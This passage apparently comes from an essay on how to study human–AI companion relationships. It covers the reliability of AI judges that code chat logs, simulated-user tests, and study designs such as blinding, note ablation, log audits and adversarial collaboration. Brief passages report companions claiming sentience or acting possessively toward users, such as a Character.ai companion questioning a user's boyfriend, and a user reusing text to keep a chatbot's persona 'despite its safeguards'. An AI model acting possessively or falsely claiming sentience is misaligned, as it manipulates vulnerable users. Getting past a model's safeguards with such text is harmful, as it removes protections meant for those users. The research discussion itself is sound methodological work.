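That person should expect to reject many of the objections. In Song's experiment, about seven in ten of the complaints from fresh Claude sessions and from GPT-5.4 matched no planted error, though some may have pointed to other real flaws. The reviewers' ratings of seriousness weren't much help in sorting them, because the outside models labelled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of the complaints that matched no planted error. So it isn't safe to check only the objections that the model rates most serious.

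A short list of objections does not mean that the claim is sound, either. Claude and GPT-5.4 together missed 65 of the 150 planted errors. A user who asks two models for objections and finds that none holds up has some reason for more confidence, but the models could easily have overlooked the most important one. A model from another company is worth including because it may raise objections that the first didn't, and the only drawback of a false objection is the time spent looking it up.

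It also matters who looks them up. The user may excuse a badly timed mention of the illness because she knows what the companion "meant", while her brother may count every clumsy sentence against the companion. She also knows things that he doesn't, such as which evenings she wanted to talk about the illness and which she wanted to forget it. They could each go through the list separately, write down their decisions, and discuss only the cases where they differ. They would not need the second model after that, or need to check whether its judgments matched theirs.

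The user can't check some of the second model's objections this way. If the objection is that software cannot care about anyone, she has no message to look up. She can consider the argument for that view as she would if she had read it in a book, but the fact that an AI system produced it doesn't make it stronger.

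## Can AI systems code relationship transcripts for researchers?

The user and her brother can look up a few dozen messages that an AI critic has flagged, but researchers often have far too many to check by hand. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 chatbot users who showed signs of delusional thinking. At ten seconds a message, one person would need almost 1,100 hours to read them once. The team therefore used an AI judge, an AI system that labels or scores material in place of a human coder.

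Companies that run chatbots also use AI judges to protect privacy. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed 131,484 conversations that the company's own model, Claude, had classified as emotional or personal, from an initial set of about 4.5 million. Anthropic used a system called Clio, which, according to *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use*, removes the need for human reviewers to read raw conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) gives the prompts and the checks.

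Such checks compare the AI's labels with people's on a small sample. Many researchers report the result as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 is what chance would give, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Study | Who held the conversations | Labelling model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
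| Moore and colleagues | The researchers, who got them from users, families and a support organisation | Gemini 3 Flash | Kappa of 0.57 on 560 messages |
| Phang and colleagues | OpenAI | An LLM that the description of the classifiers doesn't name | Checked on a "small set" of internal examples; the description gives no rate |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84% to 94% on 100 conversations |

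### From messages to percentages

Researchers start with a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and examples. Five members of Moore's team read samples of the logs. The team drafted 53 codes and kept 28. One covers messages in which the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient, and another covers messages in which the user expresses isolation. For each code, the researchers gave Gemini the definition, some examples, the message to label and the three messages before it. Gemini returned a score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of seven or more as a yes for most codes, but required at least nine for codes about harm. Over three rounds, they compared Gemini's labels with their own and revised the codebook where the two disagreed.

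The final check used ten messages that Gemini had flagged for each code and ten random ones. Three people labelled each message without seeing Gemini's answer. All the raters were authors of the paper and knew the codebook well. Agreement among them (kappa 0.61) was only slightly higher than Gemini's agreement with their majority label (0.57). This comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the majority label of three people is more consistent than any one person's and so easier to agree with.

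The random messages are the better guide to the study's percentages, since the flagged ones contain far more positive cases than the logs do.

| 280 random messages | Most raters said the code applied | Most raters said it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini said it applied | 19 | 30 |
| Gemini said it didn't | 6 | 225 |

Gemini found almost twice as many positive cases as the raters did (49 against 25). Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the judge flags true cases (*s*) and how often it flags false ones (*f*). If the judge flags a share *a* of all messages, the true share is:

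(*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *s* is 19/25, or 0.76, and *f* is 30/255, or about 0.12. Moore and colleagues report that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. If the average error rates held for this code, the corrected figure would be about 15%. This is only an illustration, because error rates vary between codes and 25 positive cases are too few to estimate them well. Still, a judge with respectable overall agreement can inflate a reported figure by almost half.

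Gemini's labels were close to useless for some codes. Its kappa was only 0.08 for messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, compared with 0.45 for people. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before people code the messages. They used it as a filter for the two most sensitive codes, suicidal thoughts and violent thoughts. Two researchers read every message Gemini had flagged for these codes and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Their review removed the false alarms but couldn't recover messages Gemini had missed, such as those that used a euphemism for suicide.

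Even perfect agreement between people and Gemini would not show that the codebook's definitions are right. Its definition of delusional thinking gives the belief that the assistant is sentient as an example, and a user who thinks the assistant's sentience is an open question would have grounds to object. An AI judge whose instructions contain the researchers' assumptions will apply them hundreds of thousands of times.

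### What the companies measured

OpenAI's classifiers label features of a conversation, such as whether the assistant used a pet name for the user. One labels whether the user trusts the chatbot to provide support, and lists "You understand me" as a sign of this. If a user writes those words to ChatGPT, the label records her trust and is not evidence that ChatGPT understands her.

Phang and colleagues also ran a four-week trial with 981 people, in which they counted a conversation as containing an emotional cue if a classifier flagged any message in it. This makes long conversations look more emotional than they are. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 87% of 200-message ones. This matters for one of the study's main findings, that heavy users show more emotional cues, because heavy users also tend to have longer conversations.

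To test for this, the researchers calculated how likely a random selection of *K* messages from the conversation would be to include a flagged one. For a conversation with *N* messages, of which *m* are flagged, the adjusted score is:

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. With *K* set at 10, a 100-message conversation with two flagged messages scores 0.19 instead of 1. The heaviest users scored relatively lower after this adjustment, but the overall pattern remained.

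The team also compared the classifiers' labels with survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, who were asked, for example, whether they considered ChatGPT a friend. The answers correlated with the labels on the users' conversations, which suggests that the classifiers detected something real about the users. However, only people who chose to answer a pop-up took part, and a correlation across many users doesn't make any single label reliable.

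Anthropic's raters practised on 11 conversations, then labelled 100. All came from users who had opted in to sharing, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug, so they may differ from conversations people keep private. The raters agreed with Claude 89.8% of the time on whether Claude had pushed back against the user. How good that is depends on how common pushback was in the sample. If the raters and Claude each found it in half of the conversations, 89.8% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.80. If each found it in 10%, the kappa would be about 0.43, because two labellers who nearly always answer no will usually agree by chance. Anthropic reports only the percentage agreement. In its main data, Claude pushed back in less than 10% of supportive conversations.

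Anthropic also found that people's messages became slightly more positive over the course of a conversation, and called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring". Claude, acting as the judge, compared the tone of a user's first three messages with that of the last three. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that people often begin by describing a problem, so their tone may improve simply because they have finished describing it. A more serious problem is that the instructions told Claude to ignore the subject and rate only the expressed feeling, and gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. A judge that followed these instructions perfectly could record an improvement in someone who had become calm about dying. The finding is therefore about the tone of messages within single conversations, and Anthropic does not claim that people were better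 off afterwards.

In this study, Claude labelled conversations with Claude for a company that would presumably prefer a reassuring answer. Outsiders can read the prompts but can't rerun them on the same conversations, because the company controls the data. Moore's team was better placed because it held the logs itself and used a Google model to judge chats that were mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### When the human coders disagree

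Ikeda and Ishikawa used GPT-4o to estimate how many of Lita's notes about itself a working version of the software would have merged. The model compared pairs of notes and judged whether the second was redundant if the first was already stored. Two members of the research team then separately labelled 100 of the pairs without seeing GPT-4o's answers.

Of the 100 pairs, one coder called 36 redundant and the other called 24, but only nine pairs were on both lists. The coders agreed on 58 pairs, and about 57 agreements would be expected by chance given their totals, so the kappa was 0.02. Each coder's agreement with GPT-4o was higher, with a kappa of nearly 0.3.

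The results may reflect a definition of "redundant" that was hard to apply consistently, which is a simpler explanation than GPT-4o understanding the task better than either person. Under the definition, which GPT-4o and the coders shared, a second note was redundant if it revealed nothing new about Lita, even if its subject was different. But they were also instructed not to describe Lita so broadly that every pair would match. Suppose one note is about the hum of a washing machine and another is about the thickness of soba broth. A coder who thinks both show an interest in small sensations will call the second redundant. A coder who thinks one shows an ear for sound and the other a sense of taste will not. If GPT-4o sometimes decides one way and sometimes the other, it will partly agree with both coders without being more accurate than either. Unless people can apply the definition consistently,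 their answers can't show that GPT-4o applied it better. Ikeda and Ishikawa didn't test whether different instructions would have brought the coders closer together.

The coders agreed with each other on 58 pairs. GPT-4o had called 17 of these redundant, and the coders judged seven of the 17 redundant (41%). It had called the other 41 not redundant, and the coders concurred on 39. But the coders agreed with each other hardly more often than chance, so their judgments are a weak standard and the 41% is uncertain.

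GPT-4o's answers also changed with the wording. Ikeda and Ishikawa tried three versions of the question on the 15 most similar pairs, and GPT-4o would have merged 100%, 6.7% and 40% of them. They adopted the third version. They also had it judge the same 398 pairs with instructions in Japanese and in English. It called about 23 pairs (5.8%) redundant with the Japanese instructions and one (0.3%) with the English.

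The team then used the coders' answers to estimate GPT-4o's errors and recalculated how many notes the software would have merged.

| Standard for "redundant" | Share of notes merged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 25.5% |
| Corrected using the pairs on which the coders agreed | 37.5% |
| Corrected using the second coder | 52.2% |
| Corrected using the first coder | 63.0% |

The correction raises the estimate even though the coders rejected most of the merges GPT-4o proposed. Out of every 1,000 pairs, GPT-4o would label about 70 redundant, and about 41 of those labels would be wrong by the coders' shared standard. But if it were also wrong about 5% of the other 930, it would miss about 45 redundant pairs. Checking only the flagged pairs would therefore have wrongly lowered the estimate.

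Ikeda and Ishikawa don't treat any of these figures as the true one. If they had skipped the human check, readers would have seen only a precise-looking 25.5%. The word "understanding" is at least as open to interpretation as "redundant". If two careful people can't agree on which of a companion's replies show understanding, an AI judge's count of those replies has no clear meaning, even if the judge agrees closely with one of them.

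### What AI coding does well

Human raters aren't a perfect standard either. In Moore and colleagues' check, the three raters all agreed on only 74% of the messages, even though they had helped write the codebook. An AI judge doesn't get tired and gets the same instructions for every message, but it may still answer the same question differently on another day. Moore's team ran Gemini at its default level of randomness, while Ikeda and Ishikawa set GPT-4o's to zero.

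Consistent errors distort comparisons less than totals. If a judge makes mistakes at the same rate in two groups, the measured difference between them will be too small but usually in the right direction. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Gemini could overcount romantic messages in all conversations without creating that pattern, but it could create the pattern if it made more mistakes in the longest conversations. For example, it could mistake roleplay for sincere statements, an error the team needed many rounds of revision to reduce.

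AI judges are especially good at finding rare events. The 69 confirmed messages about suicide or self-harm were about one in 5,700, so people reading a random sample of a few hundred would probably have found none. Because Gemini searched for candidates and people made the final decision, the team needed to read only 81 messages for this code.

Researchers can also rerun the whole analysis with a different model, a reworded question or a translated prompt to see whether the result depends on that choice. This would be impractical with human coders. A result that stays the same offers some reassurance, but less than it may seem, because models share many errors.

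Each new model needs its own comparison with human coders. *How the Analysis Works* describes a website where anyone can paste in a conversation and have Claude Haiku 4.5 apply Moore's 28 codes. The site acknowledges that it hasn't tested this model against the original sample, but claims that the model's performance is "in a similar range". It limits the confidence assigned to each label according to how well Moore's human raters agreed on that code. This is a sensible precaution for vague codes, but it provides no evidence that Claude applies the clear ones correctly.

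### AI systems in every role

Some chatbot tests use LLMs in place of both human users and human coders. One LLM plays the user, following a description of, say, someone who is coming to believe in a cosmic mission. The chatbot being tested replies, and another LLM judges the conversation. Researchers can then test every model on the same situation without exposing a vulnerable person to any of them.

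Moore and colleagues cite several tools that simulate users and judge the replies this way. One is Spiral-Bench, published in 2025 by Samuel Paech, who also co-wrote their study. They list it among the tools that detect whether a chatbot encourages delusional thinking. They report no figures on how closely its simulated users resemble real ones or how well its judge agrees with people, and a reader would need both to interpret a score.

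A simulated user may be much easier to help than a real one. Moore's logs include a conversation of 5,067 messages, and some participants' records span more than two years. One participant asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the text into successive conversations and kept revising it. A simulated user that accepts the first gentle correction would make a chatbot look safer than it would be with this participant.

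The three systems may also share an idea of what a caring reply looks like. If so, the chatbot can write such a reply, the simulated user can respond with relief, and the judge can give the conversation a high score without any real person being comforted. People can check for parts of this problem by labelling some of the conversations themselves and comparing the simulated users' messages with real logs. If both checks went well, the test would be a good measure of how a chatbot behaves in the situations it covers, but it still couldn't measure the effect on users, because all of its users are simulated.

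## Which study designs would supply an outside view?

Researchers who can't find an independent observer can still design a study so that the most likely errors don't determine the result. *More Than a Mirror* reports that Claude repeatedly said, unprompted, that it wanted an exclusive relationship, and objects that people often dismiss this pattern as something the user authored. The essay stresses that Claude kept stating this preference over two years. The repetition makes a single fluke unlikely, but most of the ordinary explanations also predict that the statement would recur.

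### What else could explain the report?

At least seven other explanations would fit what the user has seen:

- She once said something about exclusivity, and the software saved it as a note that the model receives in every conversation.
- The companion said it once by chance, and the software saved that.
- A hidden instruction tells the model to deepen the relationship or to react to her absences.
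- The company, or whoever wrote the character, made it possessive.
- She writes the way people write to a lover, and the model continues the text as a love story.
- The model says this to many people in warm conversations.
- She remembers the times it asked for exclusivity and has forgotten the times it didn't, or forgotten what she wrote just before.

Her own explanation is that the companion has a preference and keeps expressing it.

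Several of these explanations involve text that the user can't see. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. Some of the companions stored the model's conclusions about the user without her confirmation. The prompt in one of them, Miru, describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. Another, pulse, runs the model on a timer and prompts it to revise any record of itself, the user or their relationship that hasn't changed for 30 days. Feng and colleagues didn't run the software, so they don't know how often any of this happens. Even so, a user who calls a message unprompted can only mean that she didn't see a prompt.

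Stored notes can also lead a companion to exaggerate what a user has said. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), one participant complained that a companion relied too heavily on what they had said in the first session and treated occasional activities as habits. A companion could likewise treat a passing remark about not liking to share as a lasting preference.

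Commercial companions can be possessive too. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants mentioned her boyfriend, her Character.ai companion asked why she had another man, and it later sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. Another participant's romance began when she asked about an odd phrase. An AI system had ended an essay by thanking its "human partner", and when she asked what it had just written, it asked whether she would be willing.

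### Six designs

The table lists six ways to test such explanations. The four kinds of independence are those from the first section: stake, involvement, information and error.

| Design | How researchers run it | Independence it adds | What it costs | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind the participants | Vary at random who or what is replying, and hide it | Error, because expectations can't cause the difference | Deception, or consent to not knowing | What months of contact do |
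| Separate the information | Repeat the conversation with and without the user's notes, instructions and style | Information and error | Many sessions and a copy of her private notes | Whether the AI wants anything |
| Audit the logs | Compare the claim with every message and stored note | Information | Access to records, and other people's privacy | How the user would be without the companion |
| Ask informants | Question friends or family separately | Involvement, and some information | Possible exposure of the relationship | What happens in private chats |
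| Adversarial collaboration | Opponents agree on a test, then code blind | Error, because their biases differ | Time, an arbiter and two willing opponents | What the agreed result means |
| Register and repeat | Publish predictions, then have an uninvolved team repeat the study | Stake, and some error | A second study on the same model | Flaws that both studies share |

### Blinding the participants

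*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two double-blind randomised studies with 492 students in Germany. Each participant spent about 15 minutes online with a partner, exchanging written answers to questions from the Fast Friends Procedure, which psychologists use to bring strangers closer quickly. Participants thought the exchange was live, but the partner's answers had all been prepared beforehand. Real students wrote half the sets of answers, and PaLM 2, a Google language model from before 2024, wrote the other half while playing six fictional students.

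In the first study, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. Afterwards they rated how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap.

| Questions | Human answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Personal questions | 3.85 | 4.48 |

Only the difference for personal questions was statistically significant. Participants didn't know which answers came from an AI system, so enthusiasm for AI or dislike of it couldn't explain the result. The second study used only personal questions and also varied what the researchers told participants. People who believed their partner was an AI felt less close (3.72, against 4.17) and wrote answers about 8% shorter, regardless of who had written the partner's answers.

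In every group, people felt closer to their partner after the exchange than before it, usually by about one point, even though no partner had read anything they wrote. People can evidently come to feel closer to someone who has had no chance to understand them, so closeness is poor evidence of being understood.

The paper's full title adds that AI does better "only when labelled as human". The evidence for "only" is weak, because the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant. Participants also spent only a quarter of an hour with a stranger's prepared answers, which is very different from spending eight months with a companion.

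Kleinert and colleagues had to deceive participants to run the studies. While deceived, participants answered questions about subjects such as their most treasured memory. The team emailed them the truth two weeks after data collection ended, so someone who took part on the first day waited almost four months to learn it. The team also screened out people with mental health problems, which was prudent but excluded some of the people who might be most affected by an AI companion.

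A long-term user knows her companion is an AI, but researchers can hide which version of it is replying. Suppose she agrees that on some evenings over two weeks, without her knowing which, the replies will come from a session without her notes. Each night she records whether the companion seemed to want exclusivity. If she reports it equally often with and without the notes, her impression doesn't depend on them. This involves no lie, but it could still hurt her. She might confide in what she regards as a stranger, or discover that she can't tell the two versions apart. She should be able to stop at any time, exclude evenings when she needs support, and decide beforehand whether she wants to know the result.

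### Separating the information

Researchers can find out what the user contributes by repeating the conversation with parts of her input removed. Jain and colleagues did this with students' chats, and also tried unrelated conversations. In the exclusivity case, another person's notes would serve the same purpose as the unrelated conversations.

A protocol for this user might run as follows:

1. With her permission, copy the companion's notes and instructions and record the exact model version. Leave her own account alone, because test sessions would add notes to it.
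2. Write 40 scripts about ordinary subjects such as dinner or a film, with no mention of love, rivals or commitment.
3. Run each script in three ways: in her writing style with the notes and instructions loaded, in her writing style with nothing loaded, and in a stranger's plain style with nothing loaded. Restore the original copy before every session that uses it.
4. Have two coders who don't know the condition mark each session in which the companion says that it wants an exclusive relationship.

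The counts below are invented to show how to read such a result. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| What the model received | Sessions with the statement | Share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her style, notes and instructions | 24 of 40 | 60% | 45–74% |
| Her writing style only | 14 of 40 | 35% | 22–50% |
| Neither | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 3–20% |

These results would support part of her account. The companion often says that it wants exclusivity, even when no one has raised the subject in that conversation, so a brother who thought she had imagined it would be wrong.

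They would also show that she contributes a great deal. Her writing style alone raises the rate by 27.5 percentage points, and her notes and instructions add another 25. With only 40 sessions of each kind, the first effect could plausibly be from about 10 to 44 points and the second from about 3 to 44, so nobody could tell which matters more. The protocol also removes the notes and instructions together, so the researchers would need sessions with only one of the two to separate their effects.

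The three sessions with neither show that the model sometimes says this to a stranger, so she isn't the only cause. But they also count against the idea that the statement is specific to her. If the companion had asked for exclusivity in 24 of 40 sessions under every condition, she would have been right that she didn't cause it, but she would have had no reason to feel singled out.

She could reasonably object that the test is unfair. If the companion came to want exclusivity through knowing her, we would expect its statement to depend on its record of her, which is also what a sceptic expects. The researchers can make the test fairer by deleting only the notes that mention exclusivity, jealousy or commitment and running the sessions again. If the rate falls from 60% to about 35%, those notes were probably responsible. If it stays near 60%, something in the companion's other notes or its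 instructions produces the statement, and it isn't just repeating a deleted note.

Researchers can also try to reverse the effect, much as Pfungst made Clever Hans answer wrongly by keeping still. They would replace the notes with ones in which the user enjoys having several companions. If the model then says it likes an open relationship, its stated preference follows the notes. Researchers could base such notes on a real case, since three of the ten people Feng and colleagues interviewed had relationships with several models or personas at once.

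Even a clear result would leave open whether the companion wants anything. To treat its statement that it wants exclusivity as evidence that it does, an observer would need a likelihood ratio, which compares how often systems say this when they want exclusivity and when they don't. The experiment can't supply that ratio, because it compares systems with different text, and nobody knows which of them, if any, have wants. Its counts are consistent both with the view that none of them wants anything and with the view that a preference may depend on memory, as many human preferences do.

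One of Feng and colleagues' interviewees had programmed her companion to wake up on a schedule. Once, it woke and searched the website of a school she had mentioned regretting not attending. She said the waking was programmed but that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". The user in the example could take the same view of the 24 sessions. She would learn from the results what the statement depends on, but she and a sceptic could still disagree about whether to call it a decision.

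The experiment has practical limits too. Researchers can't repeat conversations with a model that the company has since retired. The notes raise the same privacy problems as donated chats. Jain and colleagues let students delete exchanges before the analysis, and six of the 38 removed a total of 14 queries. A companion user might want to remove much more, and each deletion could change the result. If the scripts ran automatically, at least no stranger would have to chat with a user's companion while knowing the user's secrets.

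### Auditing the logs

The experiment estimates what the companion tends to say now, and a log can show how it began to say so. An auditor would look for every mention of exclusivity, by either of them, and read what came before it. The earliest mention matters most. If she wrote in March that she could never share her companion, and he first asked for exclusivity in April, she has forgotten that she raised the subject first. If he raised it first, the auditor should check whether the software then saved his remark.

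At the invented rate of 7.5% for a fresh session, the chance that a companion asks for exclusivity at least once in 30 conversations is 1 − 0.925³⁰, or about 90%. If the software saves that remark and gives it back to the model each time, the companion could go on asking for years. Feng and colleagues found that GAIA, an assistant, excludes its own claims when it stores facts about the user, whereas pulse saves notes about its own quiet afternoons and later feeds them back to the model.

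Ikeda and Ishikawa, who audited Lita, recommend starting with the claim, working out which record could settle it, and marking the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. They warn that choosing the record is a judgement that someone else should check. The messages may be enough to check "he said it first", but to check "he said it unprompted", the auditor also needs the hidden instructions, the timers and the history of the stored notes. Ikeda and Ishikawa had built the system and could get these records, but outsiders usually can't get them all.

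A simpler aid would be the product feature that *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* suggests, in which replies link to the memories the software retrieved to write them. If a request for exclusivity came with a link to something the user wrote in March, she could do part of the audit herself.

A complete log also shows an auditor more than the claim requires, such as details of the user's health when the claim is about exclusivity. The user could instead search the log on her own computer and hand over only the matching passages with the messages around them, plus a random sample of other conversations to show how often the subject didn't come up. The Lita participants' consent form covered even thoughts that the companion generated but never sent, which a user may find more upsetting to read than anything in the chat.

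### Asking people who know the user

Friends and relatives can't say how often a companion asks for exclusivity in private, but they may know what happened around the same time. One friend might have a text message, sent a month before the companion first mentioned exclusivity, in which the user talked about wanting an exclusive relationship. Another might have noticed that the user stopped dating in June.

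Informants can judge a person's daily behaviour accurately. For *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) had participants carry a small device that recorded sounds around them over four days. They compared the recordings with ratings of each participant's behaviour by the participant and by close friends and family. Friends and family were as accurate as the participants, and each group's ratings often added information that the other's lacked. Vazire and Mehl also describe a study of heart disease in which spouses' ratings of a patient's hostility were related to the severity of calcium deposits in the patient's arteries, while patients' own ratings weren't.

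Friends may judge a person generously, while other informants may exaggerate problems. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire writes that close others often rated people more positively than those people rated themselves, but that their ratings still tracked reality. In *Comparing self and informant perspectives on neuropsychiatric symptoms in older adults*, informants reported more problems with memory-clinic patients' impulse control than the patients themselves did. The patients may have lacked insight or wanted to appear healthy, but the informants may also have overestimated symptoms that were a burden to them.

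A husband could have the same difficulty with an AI companion that discourages his wife from spending time with other people. Researchers would learn more by interviewing both him and a friend, provided they did so separately and asked about things both could have seen, such as cancelled plans, before asking what they thought of the companion.

Many users have someone researchers could ask about the relationship. Of the 13 people Lee, Bo and colleagues interviewed for *Large Language Lovers*, five had human partners, and only one of those had kept the AI relationship from a spouse. But a researcher who phoned that spouse would reveal it. The user should therefore choose the informants and contact them first, even though she may choose friends who approve of the relationship. Informants also need a promise that she won't see their answers, since a friend who thinks the companion is isolating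 her would otherwise have to weigh honesty against the friendship.

### Opponents who agree on a test

Finding neutral coders for the 40 sessions may be harder than finding coders with opposing biases. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together, usually with an arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) used this method to examine a well-known error in reasoning. After reading a description of a woman called Linda, people often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

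Ralph Hertwig argued that the error disappears when researchers ask how many people in a group fit each description. He also argued that people may misread "and", taking "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. Daniel Kahneman disagreed. The two stated their predictions and then tested wordings that Hertwig thought would remove the ambiguity, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Asking about numbers of people did not remove the error by itself, but the error disappeared with Hertwig's wordings when the researchers dropped the filler items from the list of options.

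Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted the results differently. In a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman observed that "People don't change their minds." Adversarial collaboration can still help readers, because they know that neither side chose the test alone. An *Erratum* (2001) to the paper credits Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez with a similar collaboration earlier.

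For the exclusivity claim, the opponents might be a researcher who has an AI partner and a psychologist who thinks that such partners only reflect their users. They would first have to agree on what counts as a request for exclusivity, since "I'd be sad if you had someone else" might be one or might be a conventional expression of affection. They would write down a rule, practise applying it to other transcripts, and say what result would change their minds. The researcher might accept that the notes are responsible if deleting the few about commitment lowers the rate to 35%. If the rate stays at 60%, the psychologist might give up the claim that the user must have asked for exclusivity in the notes.

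Each opponent would then code all 120 sessions without knowing which condition each came from, just as Hooker's experts judged the inkblot records blind. A companion with notes may mention the sister's illness and reveal its condition, so the arbiter should show coders only the relevant lines, with private details removed. An AI critic could search for lines that both coders missed, as long as the coders made the decisions. If the opponents coded a session differently, the arbiter could report the counts under each opponent's coding. A difference between conditions that appears in both sets of counts doesn't depend on which opponent was right.

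A researcher with an AI partner risks more in this arrangement than a professional disagreement, because the result may concern a relationship like their own and their name would be on the paper. They should code someone else's sessions, since it would be wrong to make users defend their own companions to get the study done.

### Predictions and repeats

A team that has run 120 sessions could find a pattern to fit almost any view. It might count only affectionate statements, leave out scripts that produced odd results, or decide that the real effect appears after the tenth message. Researchers can prevent this by publicly registering their predictions and planned analysis before they collect the data.

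Kleinert and colleagues registered eight hypotheses and rejected five. They had expected people to feel closer to human partners than to AI ones, especially after personal questions, but found no such advantage. Because they registered their predictions in advance, readers can tell that the AI's success was a surprise and that the explanation came later. The team suggests that the AI did better because its answers disclosed more about its characters, but this rests on an exploratory analysis of twelve sets of answers, six from humans and six from the AI.

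Of the 334 participants in their second study, 164 had also taken part in the first, including everyone who had answered personal questions with a partner labelled human. The second study was therefore not an independent repeat. If chance had made those AI answers seem unusually good, it would have affected both studies. An independent repeat would need other researchers to recruit new people and write new answers.

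A replication by another team can weaken even a result that opponents produced together. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test of Hertwig's wordings with 1,032 people. They found the conjunction error for Linda and no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and" explains it. They didn't find the error for a second character, James. FORRT, which keeps a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The original opponents' agreement on a fair test couldn't guarantee that their result would hold in a larger sample.

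An uninvolved team could repeat the exclusivity study's sessions with the same notes to check whether the first result was due to chance. It would learn more by using new scripts and the notes of twenty other users, since a result from one user may reflect something peculiar to her. The new users would have to consent, and the first user would have to consent again before a second team received her notes. The team would also need the same model, because an update could change the rate.

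### Can several partial outsiders replace one independent observer?

None of the people in these studies is fully independent. The coders have opinions about AI partners, the friend wants to protect the friendship, and the engineer who supplies the logs works for the company. But the philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that science doesn't need perfectly neutral individuals. Evidence supports a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and people find it hard to notice their own, but someone with different assumptions can point them out. Longino therefore considers objectivity a property of communities, which are more objective the more they expose their assumptions to effective criticism.

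She set four conditions. The community needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must share some standards that critics can appeal to. They must change their beliefs over time in response to criticism, not just tolerate it. And they must share intellectual authority equally among qualified people, so that no view wins because its holders have more power.

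Research on AI relationships meets these conditions unevenly. Users criticise researchers in online essays that researchers may never read. The company can check a study against its logs, but outsiders often can't check the company. Lee, Bo and colleagues did respond to criticism when they changed their survey after moderators objected. Longino's view would treat users as critics as well as research subjects. Their objections could still be wrong, and they would be expected to answer objections in return.

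A critic may worry that a community can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. Longino could reply that the community at least has a way to discover its mistakes. But this reply holds only if someone in the community has different assumptions or information, and having many members doesn't ensure that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three observers each accept false claims 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will accept the same false claim 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Now suppose a shared blind spot misleads all three in 20% of cases, and in the other 80% each errs independently 12.5% of the time. Each observer is still wrong 30% of the time, but all three are wrong together in about 20% of cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³). Adding more observers with the same blind spot would not bring that figure below 20%.

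In the exclusivity case, the user, her friend and both coders might all agree that the companion raised the subject on its own. They have different stakes and levels of involvement, and the coders have opposite biases. But if they have seen only the chat, none of them knows about a hidden instruction to deepen the relationship. One engineer with access to the instructions could correct them all, even if she had no expertise in relationships and owned shares in the company. She couldn't say what the request meant to the user, or whether it had led the user to stop dating.

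Partial outsiders can together replace one independent observer for a particular claim if at least one of them would see each likely error and the others can check what that person reports. Before starting, researchers can list the rival explanations and write beside each one who would notice if it were true. The study could miss any explanation that has no name beside it. A team with the full records and the results of the experiment could probably name someone for each of the seven explanations listed earlier. Nobody yet knows who would notice if the user's own explanation were true.
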